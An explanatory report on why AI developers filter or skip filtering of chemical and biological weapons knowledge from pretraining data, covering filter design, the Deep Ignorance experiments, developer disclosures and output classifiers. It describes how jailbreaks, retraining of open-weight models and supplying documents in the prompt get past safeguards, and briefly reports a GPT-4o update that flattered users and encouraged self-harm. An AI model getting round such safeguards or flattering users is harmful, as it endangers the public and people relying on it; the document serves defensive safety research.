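# Why AI developers adopt or skip hazardous-data filtering in pretraining

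## What hazardous-data filtering is and which developers report it

Hazardous-data filtering means removing documents or passages that teach dangerous knowledge from a language model's training data before training. This knowledge is mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some AI developers say they remove such text. Others leave it in and rely on safeguards applied after the model has trained on it, and many publish too little for outsiders to know which approach they take.

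A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from trillions of words. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and take most of it from the public web. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text for the company's September 2026 model. The sources include Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, and pages that crawlers gathered between about March 2013 and May 2026. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a total of 23.8 trillion tokens for Beam, the startup's first model. Nobody reads a corpus of that size before training starts, so material such as virology papers and forum posts about poisons stays in unless software removes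 it.

Many developers end pretraining with a short stage called annealing, or midtraining, which uses selected high-quality data with a larger share of technical material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained their experimental models on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens of annealing data. Developers who filter have to decide how strictly to filter at each stage.

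The practice is contentious because some knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate science or medicine and the making of weapons. For example, both a vaccine laboratory and someone who wants to start an epidemic could use knowledge of how a flu virus changes when it starts to spread through the air between mammals. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report a filtering experiment at the AI company Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They treat how precisely a developer can remove the harmful part as an open question.

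Whether the developer will release the model's weights also matters. Users can reach a closed model only through a service, where the developer can check inputs and outputs. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model, and the developer can't check those inputs and outputs or recall the copies.

### One document on its way through a filter

Commercial developers rarely describe their filters in detail. O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, published theirs in full, and it is a reasonable guide to the general method. They illustrate it with three short texts. One starts to list the steps for creating a pathogen, one advises people to cover a cough to avoid spreading pathogens, and one identifies Albert Camus as a philosopher.

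Every document first meets a blocklist, a list of terms whose presence triggers removal or closer review. The team used a language model to extract the terms from 24,453 documents of weapons-relevant biology. The line about Camus contains none of them and goes straight into the training data, as more than nine in ten documents do. Looking up words is cheap, which is why this step comes first. It is also crude: the recipe and the health advice both mention pathogens, so both go on for review. (In the real pipeline it takes two listed terms to send a document onward; the illustration makes do with one.)

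The next step is a data classifier, a model that scores training documents for hazard. The team trained a small language model on 198,184 labelled documents containing hazardous biology, ordinary biology and general text. Unlike the blocklist, the classifier assesses the whole passage, and it returns a probability that the document is unsafe. The filter removes documents that score above a threshold the developer set beforehand, so it removes the recipe but keeps the advice about coughing.

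Filtering shrinks a dataset, and a filter that targets biology leaves it with less biology text. Developers can compensate by adding other documents. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents removed from their annealing data with ones that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had then cleared, which kept the share of science in the mix about the same. Chen and colleagues started from a larger pool of text, so they still had as many examples after filtering as in the unfiltered version.

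Not every filter has all these parts. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter version without the classifier, which removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms. It removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the annealing documents. Adding the classifier reduced the share of annealing documents removed to 4.96 percent, because nearly half of the documents flagged by the blocklist were classified as harmless.

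Harmless documents that a filter removes are called false positives. Removing one has almost no effect, but removing thousands of the same kind, such as every article that mentions a virus and a laboratory in the same paragraph, makes the model worse at a branch of medicine, and customers who work in that branch will notice. Chen and colleagues found that an over-aggressive CBRN filter mainly harmed performance on ordinary chemistry and biology questions.

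A false negative is a hazardous document that the filter misses. If the model learns from it, the developer must either pay for pretraining again or rely on later safeguards to keep the knowledge from users. Lowering the classifier's threshold removes more hazardous text, but also more harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter to reduce false negatives. A company that sells a model to biologists might well set a higher threshold on the same classifier.

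A classifier's error rate is also hard to predict. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones. They graded the classifiers by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses harmful documents or flags harmless ones. A large model working from written instructions scored 0.96, and a much smaller model trained for the job scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so they tried using it only to recheck documents the small one had flagged. The filter was meant to lower scores on the CBRN questions, but models trained on data from this two-step process did slightly better on them than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones in the test, and they went back to using the small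 classifier alone.

### Later safeguards and the two standard tests

Developers can use other safeguards after pretraining, either instead of filtering the data or in addition to it. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A deployment classifier is a separate model that screens prompts and answers while a service runs and blocks the dangerous ones. Unlearning is further training intended to remove particular knowledge from a model.

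Researchers usually judge a filter by two multiple-choice tests. One is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which measures weapons-relevant knowledge indirectly, through questions that subject experts wrote to be close to dangerous material without being dangerous themselves. O'Brien and colleagues print a sample question from the biology part, WMDP-Bio, that asks what attributes a bioterrorist agent must have to be effective. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns about 25 percent. A high score is only a warning sign, since answering a question about a virus correctly is much easier than growing one.

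MMLU is a test of general academic knowledge, including biology and chemistry. A filter that works as intended lowers the WMDP score without changing the MMLU score. But most MMLU questions have nothing to do with the life sciences, so the overall score can stay nearly the same even when a model does worse on the ones that do. O'Brien and colleagues therefore report the biology questions separately from the rest, and Chen and colleagues similarly report biology and chemistry questions as a separate group.

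### What developers have put on record

OpenAI has made the most explicit statements of any large commercial developer. In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a document published with the model to describe its tests and safeguards, OpenAI writes that it uses its moderation software and safety classifiers to filter out data that could contribute to harm, such as child sexual abuse material and CBRN information. In the model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models, released a year later, OpenAI states that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o.

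*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a study of what an adversary could do with gpt-oss, reports that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. This is less selective than filtering because it removes harmless biology along with the rest. OpenAI has not disclosed how much text the CBRN filters removed or how often they erred.

OpenAI has used more general language for its later closed models. The GPT-5 system card (August 2025) describes "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". The training data section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions only one purpose for filtering, which is to reduce personal information. OpenAI's longer European disclosure for the same model refers several times to filtering "for quality and safety" without mentioning CBRN. OpenAI entered "N/A" in the official form's last field, which is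 optional and asks for any other relevant information about data processing.

Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in CBRN filtering at Anthropic in detail, comparing classifiers and stating the threshold, but they do not say that any released Claude model was trained on the filtered data. For the Claude models of September and October 2026, the summaries in Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) mention data cleaning and filtering methods "including deduplication and classification". Classification could mean a hazard classifier of the kind Chen and colleagues built, but it could as easily mean sorting pages by quality. Anthropic gives much more detail there about its deployment classifiers, which it says are designed to detect and block attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons.

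Google's standard wording is even vaguer. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) lists "safety filtering" among its data-processing steps, in line with the company's commitment to advancing AI responsibly. A year later, the training dataset entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) states only that the model is based on Gemini 3.6 Flash.

When Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, it wrote that its protections begin with "filtering the data the model learns from". It credited pretraining data filtering, along with later training and system-level guardrails, for the model's refusals on biological and chemical weapons. The section on chemical and biological safeguards in Meta's longer *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers refusals, resistance to adversarial prompts and user monitoring, but does not mention a data filter. Meta says the list is not complete.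 *Life After Llama*, an article on Meta's turn from open-weight models to this closed one, lists training data and methods among the things Meta did not disclose.

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because their later safeguards are the easiest to remove, but little is on record about it from open-weight developers apart from gpt-oss. For Beam, Reflection AI filtered out personal data and sexual content and left the detection of individual harms to future work. The leading Chinese developers publish long technical reports that barely discuss the subject. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3 discusses redundancy and diversity in the corpus but mentions no CBRN filter. Alibaba's team wrote in its May 2025 Qwen3 report that it had labelled more than 30 trillion tokens for educational value, field, domain and safety, but did not explain what "safety" covered.

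Developers of biological models, which learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of prose, have filtered more precisely. For the open version of its protein model ESM3, released in 2024, EvolutionaryScale removed sequences unique to viruses and sequences from the US government's list of especially dangerous agents and toxins. In 2025, the Arc Institute and its partners excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from the training data for Evo 2. Precise filtering is easier for biological data because public databases label each genome with its species, while English text has no labels for hazard.

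| Developer | Model and year | Reports removing CBRN data? | Detail given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (2024), gpt-oss (2025) | Yes; only general wording for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra | Type of tool, downsampling factor; no volumes |
| Anthropic | Experimental models (2025) | Yes; only "classification" for the Claude models of late 2026 | Full method for the experiment, none for products |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (2025) | "Safety filtering", CBRN not named | A phrase |
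| Meta | Muse Spark (2026) | Credits data filtering for refusals on biological and chemical weapons | A phrase |
| Reflection AI | Beam (2026) | No; personal data and sexual content only | Categories |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | No mention | None |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 (2025) | "Safety" labels, CBRN not named | A phrase |
| EvolutionaryScale | ESM3, open version (2024) | Yes: viruses, listed agents and toxins | Exact categories |
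| Arc Institute | Evo 2 (2025) | Yes: viruses of eukaryotes | Exact category |

### Announced filtering, silent filtering and no filtering

OpenAI filtered hazardous data for GPT-4o and gpt-oss and said so. For most of the other large language models in the table, readers can't tell whether the developer filtered without saying so or didn't filter at all. A reference to "safety" is not enough to tell, because OpenAI's list for GPT-4o includes CBRN under that heading but Reflection AI's categories for Beam do not. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) calls the practice "blackbox filtering" and describes it as the norm among proprietary developers, who apply their own policies and don't disclose the criteria. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025),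 "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it."

Testing a finished model is of limited help in determining whether its pretraining data was filtered. A model that declines to answer questions about pathogens may lack the knowledge, or may have it and have learned to refuse. When Meta compared Muse Spark with its rivals, it could not report chemical and biological knowledge scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because that model refused so many of the questions. Meta also found that the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5 refused only 13 and 21 percent of the prompts in a biosecurity test, while its own system refused 98 percent. These differences are informative about refusal training and deployment safeguards, but they can't be used to infer what was in the pretraining data.

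When models do answer, their scores look similar. Meta reports WMDP-Bio scores of 88.4 percent for Muse Spark, 88.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 90.1 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta says it filtered its training data, yet its model does about as well as the other two. Either the filter left in the kind of biology WMDP-Bio covers, or the model worked out the answers from the remaining data. A narrow filter, such as one aimed at production protocols, would barely affect scores on this test.

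The companies' own risk ratings also don't show which models were trained on filtered data. Anthropic treats its Claude 5.5 models as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. If Anthropic filtered the training data, this did not bring the models below that threshold. They might have been more dangerous without filtering, but finding out would require training the same model on unfiltered data for comparison. Chen et al. and O'Brien et al. trained such pairs, but as experiments rather than products.

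OpenAI had a working CBRN filter in 2024 and used it again in 2025, so it seems more likely than not that it used a similar filter for its later models, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. But this is an inference from past practice, and the general wording in the later system cards would fit equally well if OpenAI had narrowed or dropped the filter.

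## The case for removing hazardous data before training

*Deep Ignorance* argues that developers should deal with dangerous knowledge before a model learns it. Refusal training and deployment classifiers try to stop users from reaching knowledge that is still in the model, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past these safeguards. But a jailbreak can only bring out what the model has learned. O'Brien and colleagues write on EleutherAI's blog, for example, that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help anybody make one, even if it never refuses a question on the subject.

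Removing hazardous knowledge from a model after pretraining works poorly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove or change later. *Deep Ignorance* cites a possible explanation from a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, which is that later training mostly adds a thin "wrapper" over the abilities a model already has. Abilities that seem to be gone then return after a little more training. If that is right, unlearning mostly hides knowledge that a good filter would have kept the model from learning.

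The same reasoning applies to theft. Someone who steals the weights of a closed model gets everything the model learned but none of the classifiers the developer runs alongside it. The stolen copy still lacks whatever a filter kept out of the training data.

### Why the argument is strongest for open weights

The developer of a closed model can tolerate some dangerous knowledge in it because it can respond in other ways when something goes wrong. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can stop distributing an open-weight model, but the copies people already have keep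 working.

The developer of an open-weight model also can't check who its users are, watch for misuse or close an account. It can publish a deployment classifier alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can leave the classifier off. Refusal training is built into the weights, but users can undo it with further training. Casper and colleagues report that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Data filtering is harder to undo, because the user has to supply the missing knowledge.

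Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by only 6 to 12 months. When closed developers report that their models are approaching a dangerous level of ability, open-weight models may therefore reach that level soon afterwards, without the same safeguards.

This case for filtering is compatible with releasing model weights. EleutherAI releases open models itself, and O'Brien and colleagues want a safeguard that suits open release. They complain that other researchers have mostly retrofitted safeguards designed for closed services to open models, where retraining can remove them, even by accident. In the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, Yarin Gal, a senior author of the study, similarly describes the problem as how to build models that developers can give to everyone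 without raising the risk of misuse.

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering is useful for closed models too. Classifiers on a model's inputs block many attacks but are unlikely to block all of them. Also, a model that resists many different attempts to restore an ability gives strong evidence that it lacks that ability. A developer could use this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Anthropic weighs these considerations differently and has put more of its public emphasis on deployment classifiers.

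### The Deep Ignorance experiment

To measure the effect of filtering, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch that differed only in their training data. All had the same architecture and settings, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens. Filtering left less text, so the team trained the filtered models on some of it twice to reach the same total. The team also included more science than usual in the annealing data, so that the unfiltered model would learn a fair amount of the relevant biology, and trained long enough for that model to reach 50 percent on WMDP-Bio.

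The team mainly compared the unfiltered model with two filtered ones. Both filters used only the blocklist in pretraining. In annealing, the strong filter still used only the blocklist, while the weak filter added the classifier. Filtering added less than 1 percent to training computation.

Even the weak filter was cautious. Its classifier removed any document with an estimated chance of being unsafe above about 1 percent (a score above 0.0105). When the team applied both the blocklist and the classifier throughout and raised the threshold to 0.5, the filter removed 0.94 percent of pretraining documents, compared with 8.42 percent for the blocklist alone. The classifier had therefore rated roughly nine in ten of the documents flagged by the blocklist as more likely harmless than not. Documents that the weak filter removed from the annealing data include a news story about oil prices during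 the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer.

The researchers also had to fix the WMDP-Bio test, because a model could score 46 percent without any knowledge of biology by always choosing the longest answer. They gave three other language models the answer options without the questions, then removed the 405 questions that all three still got right, which left 868. They also made a second version, a cloze test, which measures the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers separately, so the model can't guess by comparing them. Random guessing would still score 25 percent on either version.

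| Model | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0% | 0% | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 8.42% | 4.96% | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |

Both filtered models score at about chance on the cloze test. On the multiple-choice test, they lose between seven and nine points but stay about ten points above chance. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that some of what remains is skill at multiple-choice tests, which is plausible given how many shortcuts they had already found. Still, only the cloze results support the claim that filtering brings hazardous knowledge down to chance.

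Filtering had little effect on general ability. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter lowered it by 0.1. The weak-filter model had a higher average score than the unfiltered one, but almost all of that gain came from one test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence of an improvement. O'Brien and colleagues had not expected that discarding nearly a tenth of the data would have so little effect. They concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than about filtering too much.

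The filtered model probably scored low on WMDP-Bio because it didn't know the biology, not because the filter had removed so many exam-style documents that the model was bad at exams. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by further training the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, which they had first screened with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed at roughly ten.

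### Retraining the filtered models

Someone who downloads a filtered model can try to teach it what the filter kept out. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by retraining their models on some 24,000 expert-selected papers related to biological threats. The longest runs updated the models' weights 10,000 times and covered about 300 million tokens. The filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio rose but remained noticeably lower than the unfiltered model's.

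For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking is a form of later training that scrambles a model's internal processing when a forbidden topic comes up, and earlier researchers had found it the most durable safeguard of its kind. Before any retraining, it worked about as well as filtering, slightly better on multiple choice and slightly worse on the cloze test. But a small amount of retraining brought the model back to the unfiltered level. Earlier studies had likewise found that several hundred steps of retraining, or fewer, were enough to undo existing safeguards. This is why the researchers claim that filtering is more than ten times as resistant to retraining.

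Retraining can disable a safeguard even when nobody intends harm. Companies often retrain an open-weight model on their own documents to suit it to their work. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on text unrelated to biology, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. This may matter to developers as much as deliberate attacks do, since far more people adapt models for ordinary reasons than for harmful ones.

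On EleutherAI's blog, O'Brien and colleagues claim tamper resistance, not tamper robustness. They count the filter as a success if the filtered model, after retraining, still knows less about the hazardous material than the unfiltered one, and they don't expect it to hold against an unlimited amount of good data. Casper describes the result less carefully in the University of Oxford announcement, saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The models did acquire some of the missing knowledge, though slowly.

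### Why data may be the attacker's main obstacle

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much. Anyone who can run 100 steps of retraining almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more, and the extra cost is small. The team's retraining runs took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. If computing power were all an attacker needed, filtering would delay them only briefly.

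O'Brien and colleagues think good data is harder to get. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and questions cost more than $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues infer that putting together a suitable collection of documents could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of experts' time. A collection that, unlike WMDP, was truly dangerous would also need authors or editors who understand weapons, and few people do. The team released its models but, as a precaution, withheld the documents that the filter had removed.

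This part of the case has less evidence than the rest. The $200,000 covered writing exam questions as well as choosing papers, so it is a poor estimate of what choosing the papers alone would cost. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that the relationship between the effort of building a dangerous dataset and the results of retraining on it is poorly understood. Their argument applies to attackers who are short of data, such as a small group without a biologist. A state weapons programme isn't short of data, though one with its own microbiologists presumably has less need of a language model.

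### Information supplied in the prompt

A filter controls what a model learns in training, but users can still give the model information later by pasting in a document or letting it search the web. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with an open-book exam. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question on each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts, meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered model scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them.

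The filtered model lacks the facts but can still use them if they are supplied. Adding circuit breaking helped on the open-book exam because it disrupts the model's handling of the topic wherever the information comes from. Filtering and circuit breaking together gave the best results across the tests, but all the defences failed when the researchers combined retraining with the open-book exam.

A footnote in the paper plays down this weakness on the grounds that an attacker whose search tool finds the dangerous documents can read them without a model's help, so the model adds little. That argument was reasonable for the chatbots of mid-2025. It assumes that finding the information is the hard part, and that a model which reads, plans and carries out work for the user adds nothing beyond what the user could have looked up.

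O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could train it without dual-use knowledge and keep that knowledge in a separate database, which the model could consult only for users the developer trusts, such as a vaccine laboratory. They did not build this system. It would address one of the main objections to filtering, that it takes useful knowledge away from legitimate scientists, but only where the developer controls access.

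### How far the results reach

The models in the study are small and weak by commercial standards. They handle only text, and the team did not train them to follow instructions. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size from 2024, scores 72 percent on the full WMDP-Bio test, against 53 percent for the unfiltered model here. The filter therefore had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a commercial product. O'Brien and colleagues also note that a failed attack gives only a lower bound on what is possible, and they think other attacks would likely recover more.

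The study measures hazardous knowledge only with multiple-choice questions about biology, and it covers no chemical, radiological or nuclear material. O'Brien and colleagues also avoided what may be a developer's hardest decision, where to draw the line between harmless and hazardous biology, by using the WMDP collection as their definition. Some of the papers they used to build the filter were also sources for WMDP's questions, so they had a good idea of what would be on the test. The retraining had the same advantage because it used the same collection. A company doesn't have a list of the questions an attacker will care about.

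Filtering also seems to work for some kinds of harm and not others. Two other research groups removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data, and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models that had seen such text. O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on one group's 1.7-billion-parameter models. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to retraining than the unfiltered one, and it was more vulnerable to some attack prompts.

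Some researchers hypothesise that filtering works better on precise knowledge than on general tendencies. A model can pick up rudeness, or a readiness to go along with a harmful request, from almost any text, and it may need to have seen bad behaviour in order to avoid it. A laboratory technique is precise and appears in few documents, so removing those documents would keep the model from learning it. If this is correct, it favours filtering for CBRN in particular, since the worry there is mostly about precise technical knowledge.

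Later results only partly support this case. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when developers remove whole scientific or engineering domains, and less well for narrow topics within a science. A company would much prefer a narrow filter, though, because it removes less ordinary science. The researchers also note that OpenAI found its filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. They can't say why, partly because model cards rarely state how much data a developer removed.

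O'Brien and colleagues thought that training a model on false information about hazardous biology might protect it better than filtering alone. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with the facts changed, then mixed the results into the annealing data. The false papers gave no clear benefit over filtering alone. In several tests, the models trained on them scored higher on hazardous biology, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology made them better at guessing.

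### O'Brien's warning

In the autumn of 2026, a little over a year after his paper *Deep Ignorance* appeared, Kyle O'Brien warned that data filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe. His own experiments had shown that attackers can still retrain a model on the relevant material or supply it in the prompt. He worried that companies were treating filtering as a complete solution and that the paper had been too optimistic. He wrote that it should have put more weight on how filtering fails.

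O'Brien also withdrew the reasoning in the footnote about search tools, explaining that he had been thinking of chatbots and had not looked far enough ahead. By late 2026 he was running Claude agents around the clock to automate his experiments, and they helped him enormously even though he already knew how to code. Similarly, an attacker who already has the right documents may still gain a great deal from a model that can work with them.

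O'Brien's example of a company whose filtering could give false comfort was Moonshot, the Beijing startup behind the Kimi models. In October 2026 Moonshot announced that it had removed hacking-related material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, and from the simulated tasks used in its later training. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures. It still did better than its predecessor. O'Brien thought this was a weak result that headlines had overstated.

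The Moonshot case concerns hacking rather than CBRN. Hacking is probably harder to filter, because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps so much with the knowledge needed to write and defend it. The case is also weak evidence that companies trust filtering too much. AsiaOne quotes Moonshot as aiming not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and a company can pursue that limited aim without believing that its filter makes the model safe.

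O'Brien still supports filtering. He calls it the simplest available measure and says open-weight developers are only now starting to invest in it. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time, then fail as models become more capable. He also wants a way to keep an open-weight model from reasoning about a dangerous subject even when the user supplies the facts, and he thinks this will take new science because scaling up known techniques won't be enough. Casper and colleagues, including O'Brien, set a more modest goal for work on tampering. They write that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most hope to make tampering burdensome.

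## The case for keeping the data and guarding the outputs

The developer of a closed model can also leave hazardous text in the training data and try to control what users get out of the model. In early 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had chosen this approach for chemical and biological weapons. His post is the most explicit public account of a decision against filtering from anyone at a leading developer. But it is short and gives no figures, and Wei had helped build the deployment classifiers that Anthropic uses instead.

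Wei acknowledged that filtering would protect against both jailbreaks and stolen weights, which is its main attraction. But Anthropic had looked into filtering and decided it wasn't right for this problem.

### Anthropic's unpublished experiments

Anthropic found that removing only very specific information, such as text directly about chemical and biological weapons, had a fairly small effect on what its models could do in those fields. This is likely because weapons work draws on much ordinary microbiology and chemistry, which a narrow filter leaves in. Casper and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about narrow filters.

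Broader filters had mixed results. Wei acknowledged that more research could have improved them, but thought that making models truly unhelpful for building weapons would probably require removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. The models would then be much less useful to scientists, and Anthropic wasn't sure that the lower risk of weapons would justify that loss. Wei limited this judgement to chemical and biological weapons, and said filtering might still make sense for subjects with little legitimate use.

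O'Brien welcomed the post but wanted more evidence before anyone changed their mind about filtering in either direction. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or a pipeline with several stages, and whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless biology. In his own work, this replacement had prevented most of the damage to ordinary biology knowledge, so a team that skipped it could easily overestimate how much damage filtering does. He also asked whether Anthropic had measured dangerous ability with textbook-style questions or with longer tasks designed by experts, and whether it had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He did agree with Wei that it will be hard to remove knowledge precisely with simple filters.

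Wei's post reports, without numbers, that narrow filters had a small effect and broad ones a mixed effect. Its claim that an adequate filter would have to remove a very broad range of science is a prediction rather than a result. An experiment that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had published a few months earlier gave a more favourable impression of filtering, and Wei didn't explain the difference. Wei and Chen's team may have used different standards, since a filter can lower a test score without giving the company enough assurance that the model won't help someone make a weapon.

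One commenter on the post wrote that Anthropic had already filtered some CBRN data for Claude Opus 4, its leading model of May 2025, to keep the model below the capability threshold at which Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards. According to the commenter, the filter did not clearly achieve this. The account is secondhand, but it fits Anthropic's report that it could not rule out the need for the stronger safeguards and so applied them.

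Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* also calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it limits every user to the same capabilities. A developer that wanted one version for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and another for the public would have to train two models, which Anthropic considers too expensive for its largest models. O'Brien has proposed a cheaper method, training one filtered model and then teaching the missing material to a copy for registered scientists.

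The same post describes an alternative that AE Studio, an outside research company, developed with Anthropic. The method adds a removable group of artificial neurons for each dual-use subject. When the model trains on virology, for instance, only the virology group changes. The developer can later delete that group or leave it in place for trusted users. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the data. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. But the research suggests that the company still sees value in controlling the knowledge in a model, and objects to filtering mainly because it is imprecise.

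### Tools and the redundancy argument

Wei expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools and rely less on what they learned in training. The open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues had already shown that a filtered model can use biology supplied in the prompt. Wei wrote that Anthropic had also tried to filter "this kind of data", but that this did not give enough assurance against misuse. Wei didn't specify whether "this kind of data" meant the pages a search tool returns or something else.

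Readers of the post drew a stronger argument from it, that even a perfect filter would be redundant. If a filter left a model with all of its ordinary knowledge and no dangerous knowledge, the model could still find dangerous information on the web and reason about it. The developer would therefore need another safeguard, either training that makes the model decline such work or a classifier that blocks it. A safeguard that can stop a model from using dangerous information it has looked up can also stop it from using what it remembers from training.

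The conclusion follows only if the output safeguard is reliable. If the safeguard sometimes fails, filtering still makes an attack harder, because an attacker who gets past the safeguard also has to give the model the right documents. Filtering probably also gives a classifier more text to check for misuse. A model that remembers a laboratory protocol can write it out in one answer, whereas a model that has to search for it first sends queries and reads pages that the developer can screen.

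The argument also depends on people reaching the model only through a service the developer monitors. O'Brien and colleagues stress this condition, which open-weight models and stolen copies don't meet. Wei was writing about models that Anthropic serves this way, so much of the apparent disagreement comes from the two sides discussing different products.

### Whether public information is worth removing

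An older argument for leaving the data in is that anyone can already find it. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that models learn from information already on the internet, and that the starting point should therefore be whether a model makes harm easier than a quick web search does.

OpenAI gave a related reason for limited concern that September, when it rated its o1-preview model a medium risk for biological threats. It argued that creating such a threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model can't replace. A high rating would have required OpenAI to add safeguards before release, possibly including the removal of CBRN data from training.

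Both arguments depend on how much a model adds to what people can already do. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reports that participants with internet access but no Claude model scored 25 percent, while those who had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63 percent. Every participant still made critical errors, and the improvement of 2.53 times was below Anthropic's threshold for concern of 2.8 times.

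This weakens the argument that public information is harmless in a model, at least for planning. It doesn't show that a filter would have removed the advantage, because some of the improvement may have come from Claude's general skill at organising a project and explaining technical material, which it would keep after filtering. Anthropic also acknowledges that experts disagree about how much practical laboratory skill matters, so a better plan may not make success much more likely.

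### How the output safeguards work

In refusal training, the developer shows the model many harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. The developer also includes harmless requests on similar subjects so that the model doesn't learn to refuse, for example, every question about chemistry. The knowledge stays in the model, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes the result as a perpetual "cat-and-mouse game" between developers and attackers.

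Refusal training can be weak on its own. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective known types, and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model's own training blocked only 14 percent of them (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

Constitutional classifiers are Anthropic's main additional protection. The "constitution" is a written list of what the system should allow, such as recipes for mustard, and what it should block, such as recipes for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to write many example prompts and answers in every category. Software then translates the examples into other languages and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifiers are smaller models that Anthropic trains on these examples, along with harmless questions written by a contractor, to recognise prohibited content. In the 2025 version, one classifier checked the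 user's prompt and another checked the answer as the model wrote it.

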